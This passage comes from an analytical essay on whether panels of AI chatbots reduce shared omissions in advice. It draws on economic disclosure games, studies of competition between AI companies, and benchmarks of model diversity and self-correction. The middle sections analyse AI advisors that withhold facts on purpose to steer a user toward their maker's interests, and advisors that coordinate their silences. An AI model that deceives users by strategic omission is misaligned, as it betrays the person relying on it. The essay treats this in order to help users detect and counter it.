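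The models seem to respond to the severity of a case but use milder language than people throughout. Every model's ratio rose on the 153 posts, and each stayed at roughly the same fraction of the human figure as before, between a third and about two-thirds depending on the model. Van Nuenen notes that the gap between models and people is widest where the commenters are most united, and argues that the models apply the same limit to their advice however clear the case is. The numbers don't quite support this, and he chose those posts because people favoured leaving, which was bound to raise the human figure.

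The milder advice may not be worse. Reddit's voting rewards blunt and confident comments, and strangers who have heard one side of a story may be too quick to recommend a break-up. The word counts are also crude. They treat "communicate" as a word about staying, so a model that wrote "leave him, and communicate your decision clearly" would score 0.5.

The bigger limitation for a panel is that these figures are averages. They show that the models softened their advice in the same direction, but not how often all four left out the option of leaving. On a post about a boyfriend who expected his girlfriend to cook, clean and travel 70 miles to his apartment, DeepSeek ended its answer with "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano gave a long analysis and only raised the possibility of reconsidering the relationship. Someone who read both would have seen the stronger advice.

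When van Nuenen told the models to answer a sample of 500 posts as a member of the forum would, the gap between them and the commenters in language about leaving shrank by 38%. So at least part of the gap comes from how the models answer by default, not from what they know or can express. He thinks safety training is the most likely reason, but his comparison can't separate its effect from that of the training text or the limits of small models.

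### Silences that differ between countries

Some omissions should differ between developers, most clearly on political topics. In Qiu and colleagues' test, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 sometimes left politically sensitive content out of its answers. China restricts what chatbots may say about such topics. A company in the United States or France doesn't have to follow those rules, so it has less reason to make its model leave out the same material. A user who asked both models might notice what was missing.

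That test doesn't show what American or European models leave out, and their makers may have sensitive subjects of their own. To find out, someone would have to ask models from several countries the same political questions, in several languages, and check each answer against a list of points written in advance. A panel of models from different countries would help most if their omissions overlapped very little.

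A model's country of origin is a much weaker guide outside politics. In van Nuenen's comparison, the Chinese model gave the advice closest to an American forum's, and an American model gave the advice furthest from it. No government has a reason to hide the American citizenship rule from the woman in Chicago, so a model from another country would mention it only if its training happened to differ in some other relevant way.

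## Advisors that withhold information on purpose

So far, advisors have mostly left out the same points by accident, because the points were hard to think of or the models had similar training. An advisor may also leave out a point on purpose, to keep the decision from moving away from what it or its maker wants. Suppose one of the chatbots the woman in Chicago consults is run by a relocation company that earns a fee whenever a customer moves. The company gains if its chatbot leaves out anything that might make her stay.

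A second advisor could help more against deliberate omissions than accidental ones, because it may have a reason to mention what the first one hides. Economists have studied when this happens, mostly with lobbyists, salespeople and lawyers in mind. In their models, an advisor "wants" an outcome if it answers in whatever way makes that outcome more likely. For an AI advisor, the goal could be the model's own or that of the company that trained it.

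### Why silence can be bad news

A disclosure game is a model in which an advisor may stay silent but can't lie. This fairly describes advice that the reader can check. A false claim about immigration law could get the relocation company into trouble, but the reader can't look up a warning the company never wrote.

Suppose she has decided to go and only needs to know how many months to stay in Chicago first to sort out her immigration papers. The right answer is 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, all equally likely. The company's advisor knows the answer and can prove it, but wants her to leave as soon as possible. If the advisor says nothing, she stays for the average of the answers she thinks are still possible.

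If she infers nothing from silence, she waits 6 months. The advisor then reveals an answer of 0 or 3 and has nothing to gain from revealing 6, 9 or 12. Once she realises this, she takes silence to mean 6, 9 or 12 and waits 9 months. But the advisor would then rather reveal an answer of 6 than have her wait 9, so silence must mean 9 or 12, and she waits 10.5. The advisor would then reveal an answer of 9 too, so silence can only mean 12. If she follows this reasoning to the end, she learns the right answer every time, even though the advisor would prefer to mislead her.

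The reasoning is weaker if the advisor may not know the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it knows nothing, and it can't prove its ignorance. Out of 100 cases, it is ignorant in 50, where the right answer averages 6 months. In another 20, it knows that the answer is 9 or 12 months and hides it. If the advisor says nothing, she should therefore wait (50 × 6 + 20 × 10.5) / 70 ≈ 7.3 months, which is too short in all 20 cases where it hides the answer.

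| Chance that the advisor knows | Answers it hides | Her wait after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | 12 months |
| 90% | 12 | 9.9 months |
| 50% | 9 and 12 | 7.3 months |
| 10% | 9 and 12 | 6.2 months |

AI models often leave out information because they never learned it or fail to recall it, so deliberate withholding is easy to mistake for an unintentional omission.

She also needs to know what the advisor is silent about. In this example, she has already asked about her immigration papers. When she asked only whether to take the job, she couldn't have suspected that a warning about re-entry permits was missing, because she had never heard of them.

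### When opposed advisors can replace the reader's knowledge

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined whether competition between advisors brings out all the relevant information when the reader can verify it. They found that one advisor may be enough if the reader knows which facts matter, knows what the advisor wants and reasons carefully about its strategy. If she lacks that knowledge or skill, adding competing advisors isn't generally enough. But if the advisors' interests are opposed enough, competition can reduce or even remove her need for that knowledge and skill.

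Suppose her current employer also runs an advisor, and wants her to stay in Chicago for as long as possible. Both advisors know the right answer, and she naively waits 6 months if neither says anything. The relocation company's advisor will tell her if the right answer is 0 or 3 months, and her employer's will tell her if it is 9 or 12. If it is 6, she waits the right time anyway, so in every case she gets it right without having to think about anyone's motives.

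Opposed advisors can also tell her about things she didn't know to ask about. Her employer's advisor has a reason to mention the risk to her green card even if she has never heard of it. This is the best argument for using a panel to guard against strategic withholding.

But the employer's advisor has to know about the risk, and the two advisors have to be opposed on the point in question. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) explains that full disclosure in Milgrom and Roberts's model requires at least one advisor to want the truth known, whatever it is. The employer and the relocation company disagree about Lisbon, but both might prefer that she never hears about a better job at a third company.

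### Advice that the reader can't check

Opposed advisors also help when advisors can say anything they like, but less reliably. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (1999) study two experts who both know the right answer. Each has a bias *b* that everyone knows. If the best action for the reader is θ, the expert wants her to choose θ + *b*.

Even a small bias makes advice vague. Suppose the right wait could be any length from 0 to 12 months, and her employer's advisor wants her to stay one month longer than that. If she believed its exact figures, it would always add a month. The most it can credibly tell her is whether the right wait is shorter or longer than 4 months, and she would then wait 2 months or 8, the middle of each range. If the right wait is exactly 4 months, the advisor wants 5, which is halfway between 2 and 8, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 2 months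 if the right wait is shorter than 4 and 8 months if it is longer, so it has no reason to lie about the range.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, when two experts are biased in the same direction, the reader does just as well by consulting only the less biased one. Adding an expert with the opposite bias does help, unless both biases are extreme. The pair can then reveal the exact answer over part of the range, even in some cases where neither would reveal anything alone, but no pair of biased experts reveals it over the whole range.

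By this logic, three chatbots that all profit from her move could be no more useful than one. But the experts in the model all have the same information, so it leaves out the other benefit of a second advisor, which might have information the first one lacks.

### Opposed advisors are not always best

Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee (2017), in *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games*, include both benefits. The reader can again check the experts' claims, but each of the two experts either knows the right answer or knows nothing. In this model, the best panel depends on how often the experts know the same things.

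Their model applies easily to the Chicago example. Any wait from 0 to 12 months is equally likely to be right, each advisor has a 50% chance of knowing the answer, and the woman wants to keep her average squared error low.

If one of her advisors is from a relocation company and the other is from her employer, the first reveals only waits below 6 months and the second reveals only waits above 6 months. Whatever the right answer is, only one of them will reveal it, so she has a 50% chance of hearing it.

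With two relocation companies, both advisors are willing to reveal a short wait. If what one knows is independent of what the other knows, she has a 75% chance of hearing it. Neither will reveal a long wait, but silence from both is a strong sign that the wait is long, so she waits 8 months if she hears nothing. Both advisors therefore have a reason to reveal any wait of up to 8 months.

| Advisors | Her wait after silence | Average squared error |
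|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 12 |
| One relocation company | 7 months | 8.2 |
| A relocation company and her employer | 6 months | 6 |
| Two relocation companies, independent knowledge | 8 months | 5.3 |
| Two relocation companies that always know the same things | 7 months | 8.2 |

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that when the advisors' knowledge is independent, the best panel has two advisors with the same extreme aim, however likely they are to know the answer. Their proof assumes that the possible answers follow a log-concave distribution, such as a uniform or normal one, which doesn't put too much weight on extremes. It also assumes that the harm from an error doesn't grow too steeply with its size. In one example with very steep harm, two advisors with opposed aims did slightly better, with an expected loss of 1.06 compared with 1.07.

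If the advisors tend to know the same things, a second relocation company adds little, because it seldom knows an answer that the first one doesn't. This correlation doesn't affect the opposed pair, because only one of them would reveal any given answer. Opposed advisors are therefore best when the correlation is above a certain level, which is about 0.2 in the Chicago example.

The omissions in the two 2026 studies had average correlations of about 0.6 and 0.4. If AI advisors' knowledge is that correlated, the woman should choose opposed advisors. This comparison is rough, because models also omit things they know.

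The case for two relocation companies also depends on how she interprets silence. If she responds to silence by waiting 6 months instead of 8, their advisors will hide every answer above 6, and her average squared error will rise to 7.5, compared with 6 for the opposed pair. So opposed advisors are the safer choice for someone who doesn't know what her advisors want or doesn't think about why they might be silent.

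### How competition can reduce disclosure

Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competing advisors reveal less than colluding ones would. Each of two drug companies decides whether to let customers find out if its drug would work well for them. Each drug works well for 20% of customers. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy that drug only if it is more than 50% likely to work well for them.

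| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | Each sells to 25% | 1 sells to 40%, 2 sells to 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 1 sells to 20%, 2 sells to 40% | Each sells to 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies decided together, both would reveal the information.

The problem disappears if each company can also reveal whether its rival's drug works. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition can't lead to a less informative outcome than collusion if each advisor could, by itself, provide any extra information the whole group could. If this condition fails, collusion would be more informative for some preferences.

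AI advisors nearly meet the condition when they all know the same facts, since a chatbot can discuss its rivals' products as well as its own, but they don't meet it when only one of them knows the relevant fact. The model also assumes that no advisor can drown out another with useless messages, but someone reading a real panel's answers can miss a warning among the padding.

When disclosure is costly, adding an advisor can make the others disclose less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) models advisors who may each hold one piece of evidence about a yes-or-no question. If disclosing and concealing are both free, an advisor reveals the same evidence whether or not there are others. But if disclosing is costly, an advisor whose evidence mildly favours its side has less reason to disclose once another advisor is added, because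 it expects the new advisor's report to move the reader towards the truth anyway. The reader can end up worse off with the new advisor than without it, even if the new advisor has the opposite bias.

The effect reverses if concealment costs money. An advisor that hides bad news expects an extra advisor to bring the reader closer to the truth, so hiding it is less likely to be worth the cost. Kartik and colleagues mention one such cost, the $70 million fine that an American regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. In their model, an extra advisor always benefits the reader when concealment costs money.

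A disclosure cost for a chatbot could be the risk of annoying the user with a long answer or saying something that creates legal liability. Laws that penalise harmful omissions would raise the concealment cost. We don't know which cost is larger for today's chatbots, so we can't tell from this model whether adding a sixth advisor would make the first five more or less forthcoming.

### Should advisors confer before they answer?

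Asking each advisor separately is a good idea because models tend to copy answers they see and because advisors may act strategically. In Krishna and Morgan's model, the second expert hears the first and adds nothing if their biases are similar. Krishna and Morgan note that if neither expert knew about the other, the reader would surely gain from combining their advice. Order can also matter, since an expert with an extreme opposing bias doesn't help if it speaks last.

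Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that when advisors answer in turn, an advisor might also withhold information it would like known, because revealing it would prompt the others to reveal things the advisor would rather hide.

Sharing evidence is different from agreeing on an answer. If a rule forced the relocation company and her employer to show each other everything they knew before advising her, both would know the right answer 75% of the time, because at least one of them already does. Whichever one liked the answer would then tell her. Her average squared error would fall from 6 to 3, which is lower than with any panel in the table. The rule would not help her if both advisors were relocation companies, because either one would already tell her if it knew the wait was short.

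Opposed advisors wouldn't share this evidence voluntarily, because each would be giving its opponent the facts it wants to hide. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention that transparency rules force members of some parliamentary and judicial panels to share documents. The woman can't force two chatbots to do the same. She can collect their answers separately and then show each one the other's sources, but this can't reveal a document that neither of them cited.

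### Competition between AI companies

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines whether competition could protect a user even if no AI company shares her interests. In the paper's game, each company first commits to a model, meaning a fixed rule for responding in any conversation. The user knows these rules, talks to the models separately and chooses the action that looks best to her. Each company cares which action she chooses, but may not want the one she would choose if fully informed.

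They assume that some weighted average of the companies' interests comes close to hers. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for her in situation *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *U*₁ to *U*ₖ be the same for the *k* companies. There must be weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and situation

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

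where ε is the largest error. Nobody has to know the weights, but they must exist.

One example is a doctor who consults AI models built by drug companies. Suppose drug A has a value of 0.6 for the patient and drug B has a value of 0.5. Company A adds 0.2 to the value of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 from its rival's, and company B does the reverse. Company B therefore prefers drug B, by 0.7 to 0.4. But the two companies' values average to 0.6 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B, which are the drugs' values for the patient.

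An equilibrium is a situation where no company could gain by changing only its own model. In any equilibrium, the user loses at most 2ε in expectation compared with using a perfectly aligned model. Suppose she lost more than that. She would then gain more than 2ε if any one company switched to the most helpful model possible. The weighted average of the companies' interests follows hers to within ε before and after the switch, so that average would rise too, and at least one company would gain from switching. The original situation therefore wasn't an equilibrium.

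This proof requires that a perfectly aligned model could tell the user the best action. Collina and colleagues also prove that the guarantee holds without this requirement if the user evaluates every model and then uses only the best one.

The companies must also respond to competition from each other. In one example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose interests add up exactly to hers, which satisfies the assumption. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge's expected score is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without hearing any advice, so the lawyers don't help her.

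The game assumes that a person knows how each model behaves and can work out which one serves her best. This is its most doubtful assumption for someone looking for omissions, because if she can't see what a model leaves out, she may prefer the one that hides more. The companies in the game also all have the same information, so competition can't reveal a fact that none of them knows.

### Do the companies' interests average out?

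Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of AI judgments can match a target better than any single one. In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini rated 1,000 moral scenarios with a prompt representing the user's values, then again with each of 100 rewordings of that prompt, representing 100 imperfect models. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single rewording. In a similar test with human film ratings as the target, the best mixture whose weights added up to 1 had about 71% less error.

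Equal weights worked badly. For films, the simple average was worse than the best single rater. This is evidence against averaging a panel's advice and expecting the biases to cancel, but it is consistent with the theory, which requires only that suitable weights exist.

These experiments provide little evidence about the interests of real companies. The 100 raters were one model under different prompts, and none was trying to influence anyone. A further test used survey answers from nine language models and a sample of people, and again the best mixture was closer to a person's answers than any single model was. But all of these tests measured average error, while the guarantee depends on the largest error for any action in any situation. One important omission could make that error large while barely changing the average.

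They also simulated the competition with small tables of interests and up to six companies. The user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes no better. In most cases, adding a second company significantly improved the user's result. The simulations confirm that the mathematics works for these tables, but they don't show whether real companies behave like the simulated ones.

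Collina and colleagues suggest another reason the assumption might hold. If every company tries to match the user's interests but makes its own random errors, the average of many companies will be close to those interests. Their formula shows that 415 companies are enough to keep ε at or below 0.1 with 95% probability for a decision with 10 actions and 10 situations. Fewer might be enough with well-chosen weights. The more serious problem is that the errors must be independent and centred on what the user wants, while separately built models seem to share many of their errors.

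### Many users and personal advice

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the game to many users who want different things. Each user picks one company's model. The companies may know different things, so the guarantee compares each user's result with what an aligned advisor could do using only the information the companies have in common.

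The answer depends on whether companies can offer different models to different users. If they can, and if a version of the averaging assumption holds for each user, every user gets close to that benchmark in every equilibrium. Whenever one user is doing badly, some company can gain by offering her a better model without changing what it tells anyone else.

If each company must give everyone the same model, all the users can do badly. Collina and colleagues describe a case with two companies and two users. Company 1 wants user 1 to know the truth, but it cares more about keeping the truth from user 2. Company 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. Both companies stay silent because anything they reveal would reach both users. The users' results can then be almost as bad as possible, even though they would have done very well with a fully informative model.

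A stronger assumption makes the shared model work in some cases. Each company's interests must be close to a weighted sum of the users' interests, and every user must have positive weight with at least one company. The guarantee is weaker for users with little weight. Collina and colleagues tested this with survey data, treating political groups as users and language models as companies. For the worst-served group, the multiplier on the error was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. With a multiplier of 7, an error of 0.05 would allow a loss of 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the multiplier.

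In the model, personalization helps even though a company that knows a user well could choose which facts to hide from her. Competition prevents this because she can compare the personalized versions that every company offers. The result doesn't apply if only one company has her history or if she never tries the others.

### An omission that suits every company

The averaging assumption fails when every company gains from the same omission. Suppose going to a free legal clinic is worth 0.8 to the woman in Chicago and relying on chatbots is worth 0.6. Every AI company wants what is best for her, except that it subtracts 0.3 from the value of the clinic because it would lose her as a customer. Each company therefore values the clinic at 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 it assigns to chatbots.

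Any weighted average of identical interests equals each of them, so the 0.3 never cancels. The constant *c* can split it evenly between the two options, leaving an error of 0.15 on each. With ε = 0.15, she can still lose up to 0.3 under the guarantee.

If she wouldn't think of the clinic unless someone mentioned it, every company staying silent is an equilibrium, because a company that mentioned it would get 0.5 instead of 0.6. She loses 0.2, which is within the guarantee. Adding 50 more companies with the same interest would not change this outcome.

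A single advisor without that interest would be enough. If a legal charity ran a model that valued both options as she does, all the weight could go on that model, and ε would be zero. So she should look for an advisor that wouldn't lose money if she learned a particular fact. She might also reach the right answer without the charity if she asked every chatbot whether a clinic would serve her better and treated evasive answers as a yes, but she would have to think of the clinic first.

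Real companies may not behave like those in this example. Escher and colleagues found that every chatbot they tested often pointed users to outside legal help. Such referrals might benefit a company by reducing its legal risk or earning users' trust.

### If the advisors coordinate

Most of these results assume that each advisor decides for itself. Coordination would affect them in different ways.

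| Model | Effect of coordination |
|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Opposed advisors could trade silences over several questions, and the reader would need to be suspicious again. |
| Krishna and Morgan | Two experts could act as one with a compromise bias, which might be smaller than either expert's own. |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Two advisors with the same aim would change little. Opposed advisors have no joint gain to share on a single question, so they too would have to trade over several. |
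| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Advisors that can report only on their own products might reveal more. If each can report on everything, coordination can't help the reader. |
| Kartik and colleagues | Advisors could share the cost of disclosure, or agree to save it by staying silent. |
| Collina and colleagues | Companies could punish any member that became more helpful, so the guarantee would no longer hold. |

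Coordination isn't always bad for the reader. If the prosecutor and defence lawyer in the judge's case worked together to maximise their combined score, they would tell her everything, because their combined score is the same as hers. The scores match only because the two lawyers' biases cancel when both count equally. If the legal clinic's rivals worked together, they would still benefit from keeping quiet about the clinic.

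Advisors may also coordinate without communicating. If the relocation company and her employer both built their chatbots on the same model, and that model tended to hide certain facts, both chatbots could hide them. Their different instructions would make them look opposed, but she would still have to find out whether those instructions were enough to make one of them reveal the hidden facts.

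## Whether different prompts or different models reduce shared omissions

The woman in Chicago can try to make her advisors differ more if they all leave out the citizenship rule. She could ask one chatbot the same question again, have it answer as an immigration lawyer, or tell it to look for what is missing. She could also give it other documents to read, or use a model from another company. Each change helps with only some causes of omission. The entries in the table follow from the four causes, but nobody has measured these effects.

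| What she changes | Model never learned the point | Model fails to recall it | Model drops it when selecting | Model withholds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the same model again | No | Can help | Can help | Unlikely |
| Assigns a role or viewpoint | No | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Asks for missing points | No | Can help | Can help | Unlikely |
| Supplies different sources | Can help | Can help | Unlikely | Unlikely |
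| Uses a model with different post-training | Unlikely | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Uses a model from another developer | Can help | Can help | Can help | Can help |
| Uses a model with different training text | Can help | Can help | Can help | Unlikely |

Switching to another developer's model can help in every column because it changes the training text, the post-training and the company's rules. But companies' training overlaps, so switching may not help with her question. If an advisor is withholding something, her best alternative is one whose maker has the opposite interest, such as her employer's.

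### Asking the same model again

A model picks its words partly at random, so a second answer may contain a point that the first left out by chance. Suppose advisor A misses 40 of 100 points, and in any new answer it has an even chance of mentioning each of 12 of them but no chance of mentioning the other 28. A second answer then reveals 6 of the 40 on average, a third reveals 3 more, and a fourth 1.5 more. Even a thousand answers would reveal no more than 12. Gekhman and colleagues found real cases like the other 28, in which a model's internal activations favoured the right answer but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

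She could raise the temperature, a setting that makes answers more random by giving unlikely words a better chance. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested this with seven models and 100 questions people had asked chatbots about contested subjects such as religion and gender politics. Yao collected 20 answers to each question from each model, had another model split them into separate opinions, and measured how far apart the opinions were in meaning. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 made almost no difference to that distance.

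*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) found a wider range of answers at higher temperatures, but some of those answers fell outside the range of what people wrote for the same tasks. In advice, some of the extra points might be made up, like the Portuguese exam that doesn't exist.

Changing the language a model reasons in looks more promising. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports drawing up to 200 answers per question from one small model, Qwen3-8B. The model kept finding new answers when it reasoned in a language picked at random from about 100, but ran out sooner when it always reasoned in the same language. The gap widened as more answers were drawn. Portuguese writing about Lisbon may well cover matters that English writing doesn't. But the experiment counted distinct answers, which doesn't show whether any of the new ones would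 affect a decision.

### Giving each advisor a role

Assigning a role to a model may help it include a point that it has learned but wouldn't otherwise connect with the question. For example, a model told to answer as an immigration lawyer may be more likely to mention the citizenship rule, but the role can't supply the rule if the model never learned it.

Yao's simplest role was one sentence that gave the model a job, such as elementary school teacher. Using a different job for each of the 20 answers made the opinions much more varied. The gain was about 2.5 times that of the best of four other changes, which included the higher temperature and an instruction to consider diverse perspectives. Adding an age, race and location to the job didn't consistently help, and on some models it narrowed the range again.

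Using more roles mattered more than making them detailed. Yao split the 20 characters into four groups of five and found that 59% to 82% of the kinds of opinion in each group were missing from the others. Chance explains part of this, since two random halves of the answers given without roles differed by about 30%.

Roles also made the models express fewer opinions. With the longest character profiles, the 20 answers contained an average of 204 opinions, compared with 338 without any role. When Yao compared equal numbers of opinions, the profiles produced 13% to 61% more kinds of opinion. But the answers without roles contained 66% more opinions, so they may have covered just as many kinds in total, which is what matters when looking for omissions.

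A bigger problem with applying these results to advice is that Yao was studying opinions, so the model that split up the answers discarded factual statements and practical instructions. Neither the citizenship rule nor the advice to apply for a re-entry permit would have counted. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025) also reports that roles lead to more diverse and comprehensive ideas, but it studied a creative task, where an extra wrong idea does little harm.

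Wigler and Tsfasman (2026), in *Reach Into The CHOIR*, compared the effects of changing the role and changing the model. They asked nine models for a ranked list of 25 answers to each of the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used, and grouped answers with the same meaning. They also had each model answer under five detailed personality profiles. They then used a simple classifier to predict from a list's contents which model and which profile had produced it.

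It named the right model 87.7% of the time, when guessing would have succeeded 11% of the time. Profiles were much harder to tell apart. Even when the classifier compared only lists from the same model, it named the right profile 32.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. So a profile changes what a model lists, but the choice of model changes it more. (A model can also be easy to recognise by its padding, so these figures don't show which change adds more useful points.)

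Giving every advisor the same role can make their answers more alike. On 82 of the 100 requests, the nine models' lists overlapped more when the models shared a profile than when they had none. If the woman has all her advisors answer as cautious immigration lawyers, she may hear more about the law but have fewer differences to compare. She would do better to assign a lawyer's role to one and an accountant's to another.

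A role can also sometimes get a model to give information it would otherwise withhold. In the IatroBench case about alprazolam, the same model gave a psychiatrist the schedule that it had refused a patient, although there the role belonged to the person asking. In van Nuenen's study, the models' advice came closer to people's when he told them to answer as a member of the forum. Choosing the role is difficult, because someone who thinks of asking for a lawyer's view already suspects that the move might raise a legal problem.

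### Asking for what is missing

Telling a model to think more broadly takes even less effort than giving it a role, but the evidence on whether it helps is conflicting. Yao's instruction to consider diverse perspectives had a negligible effect. Wigler and Tsfasman told models to "push beyond your first instincts" and construct their answers by reasoning. On 65 of the 100 requests, more than half the ideas in the resulting lists were absent from the ordinary lists.

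Some of those ideas would probably have turned up without the instruction, in a second batch of ordinary lists. Both versions also asked for 25 items, so a new idea usually replaced an old one. The woman should therefore keep the first list and add the second to it.

A neutral follow-up worked more reliably. When Yao asked each model twice more for any other thoughts on the topic, the range of opinions increased on all seven models, with or without roles. Detailed character profiles helped least in group discussion. At equal numbers of opinions, they added 46% more kinds of opinion when each character answered once and alone, 82% when each also got follow-up questions, and only 15% when five characters discussed the question and could read each other's replies. So it makes sense to ask each advisor separately, then ask what else it would add.

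Wu and colleagues, who created the NOHARM medical benchmark (not the Wu who led the council study), tested an instruction to be complete on general-purpose models and clinical tools. The general-purpose models did better with the instruction, but many of the clinical tools did better without it, probably because their makers had already given them detailed instructions.

### When a model reviews its own answer

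She could also ask a model to check what it has already written, but models often fail to correct a mistake in their own answer even when they would correct it in someone else's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured this by planting the same mistake either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The mistakes included both simple ones, such as saying that 1 + 1 is 3, and harder ones, such as errors in long mathematical solutions.

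The self-correction blind spot is

1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

If a model corrects 80 out of 100 mistakes in the user's messages but only 28 of the same mistakes in its own replies, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average across 14 openly published models that don't reason before answering was 64.5%. For two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 52.5% and 41.4%.

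A lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot, because the mistakes were identical. Adding the single word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%, and further training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes cut it by 76.0%. Tsui thinks the blind spot arises because ordinary training examples rarely show anyone changing their mind. In five common collections, at least half the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. Two large collections written by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 such words per example, so newer models that reason before answering may well have smaller blind spots.

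This suggests pasting an answer into a fresh conversation, as if someone else had written it, and asking for corrections. But this worked less well on mistakes the models had made themselves. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as though they came from the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the knowledge to recognise them, which a second look can't supply.

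The mistakes Tsui studied were also all things a model had written, whereas an omission leaves no text to correct. Chen and colleagues found that models are much worse at spotting omissions from a list than wrong entries in it. If A left out the citizenship rule, asking it to review its answer is therefore a weak remedy.

### Supplying different sources

A model can mention a rule it never learned if it reads the rule first. The woman could give one advisor the government's pages on permanent residence and another a guide to Portuguese taxes, and their answers could differ usefully even if both advisors were the same model. She would have to choose the documents, though, and an advisor that read about the citizenship rule might still leave it out.

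On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, several clinical tools that search medical articles and guidelines before answering did better than general-purpose models. That fits the idea that sources reduce omissions, but the tools' makers had also designed them for medical questions in other ways, so the search may not explain the whole difference. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Vishwanath and others in which general-purpose models did better than specialised clinical tools.

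### Changing the model

Two models with the same pretraining but different post-training have learned much of the same information but can differ in what they include in an answer. Consulting the second model could help if post-training caused the first to leave the point out. Goel and colleagues' comparison gives some reason to think this is often the cause, since the models' errors were more alike after instruction tuning than before. But the woman can rarely change only the post-training. Her practical option is to use a model from another company, which changes the pretraining too.

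Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), in *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, measured how much variety using different models adds. Sixteen models from ten families each wrote 30 interpretations of each of 15 invented psychotherapy cases. The researchers chose cases that therapists can reasonably interpret in different ways, then measured how similar the models' texts were in meaning.

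They used the similarities to calculate an effective number of voices, which is 1 if all sixteen texts are identical and 16 if no two have anything in common. (It is the exponential of −Σ *p* log *p*, where the *p*'s are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1.) The sixteen models had an average of 1.69 effective voices, compared with 1.43 for one model answering repeatedly.

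The result is less discouraging than it sounds. The formula gives about 1.7 for sixteen texts if every pair has a similarity of 0.91, on a scale where 1 means identical. Any two texts of 600 to 800 words about the same patient, written to the same four-part outline, will be very similar on that scale. If one of them also had a sentence warning of a danger the others had missed, the score would hardly change. So the study shows that the texts were alike overall, but not how many separate points they contained.

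It did find that which model wrote a text explained 47% of the variation in how far the text was from the others, compared with 20% for the case. But the model that differed most from the rest changed when the researchers changed the panel. The woman therefore can't look up which model is most different, because that depends on which others she is already using.

Two other papers come closer to counting the different answers models can give. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared how much of the range of possible answers each of 18 open models covered. No model was best on every question. On a set of real users' requests, more than five models each had a clear lead on at least 5% of the requests, and choosing the best model for each question looked more promising than relying on any one model. A person asking for advice doesn't know in advance which model will be best for their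 question, which is a reason to ask several.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* pooled answers from a growing number of models and measured how much of the range of human answers they covered. Each added model tended to contribute less, and even the whole pool covered less than a fixed-size sample of people. The tasks were creative, including fan fiction, but if the same is true of advice, asking another person might add points that another model would leave out.

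### Mixed teams on a medical benchmark

The 2026 revision of NOHARM has the best comparison of mixed and unmixed teams for advice with a written standard. Its standard is still physicians' ratings of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, and omissions still make up more than 80% of severe errors. Specialists also created 1,000 variants by choosing ten changes to each case, such as an extra detail of medical history, that alter how it reads but not what the doctor should do.

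Wu and colleagues combined three leading models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in three ways:

- In self-review, a model revises its own answer.
- In a serial chain, one model answers and a different model revises the answer.
- In a parallel panel, the models answer separately and one of them combines the results.

The parallel panel most resembles the woman's comparison because each model answers before seeing the others' answers. In a serial chain, the second model starts from the first one's answer and may adopt its interpretation of the case.

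Wu and colleagues compared teams of the same size that ended with the same model to find the effect of mixing models. Teams that included other companies' models scored 2.6 percentage points higher than teams in which a model reviewed only itself. The gain is modest but fairly convincing, because neither team size nor the final model can explain it. The comparison had no team of two different models from one company, so it doesn't show that the models had to come from different companies.

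The choice of final model made more difference than whether the team was mixed. Some teams did worse than the best model alone, and the gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. A weak reviewer can remove a good recommendation or add a harmful one. The score combines both kinds of error, so the 2.6 points can't be converted into a number of omissions found. A person who read the separate answers would also see points that the final model removed.

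The 2025 version of the paper had reported larger gains. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher for safety than the five best single models. But only about 30 of the 177 set-ups were single models, and the top five of a large group will usually beat the top five of a small one even if teamwork has no effect. The best team began with Llama 4 Scout, which had the lowest score of any single model for avoiding treatments of doubtful value. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a clinical search tool then revised its answer. A model that suggests too much may work well as the first member of a team if stronger models check its suggestions, although one team is weak evidence for this.

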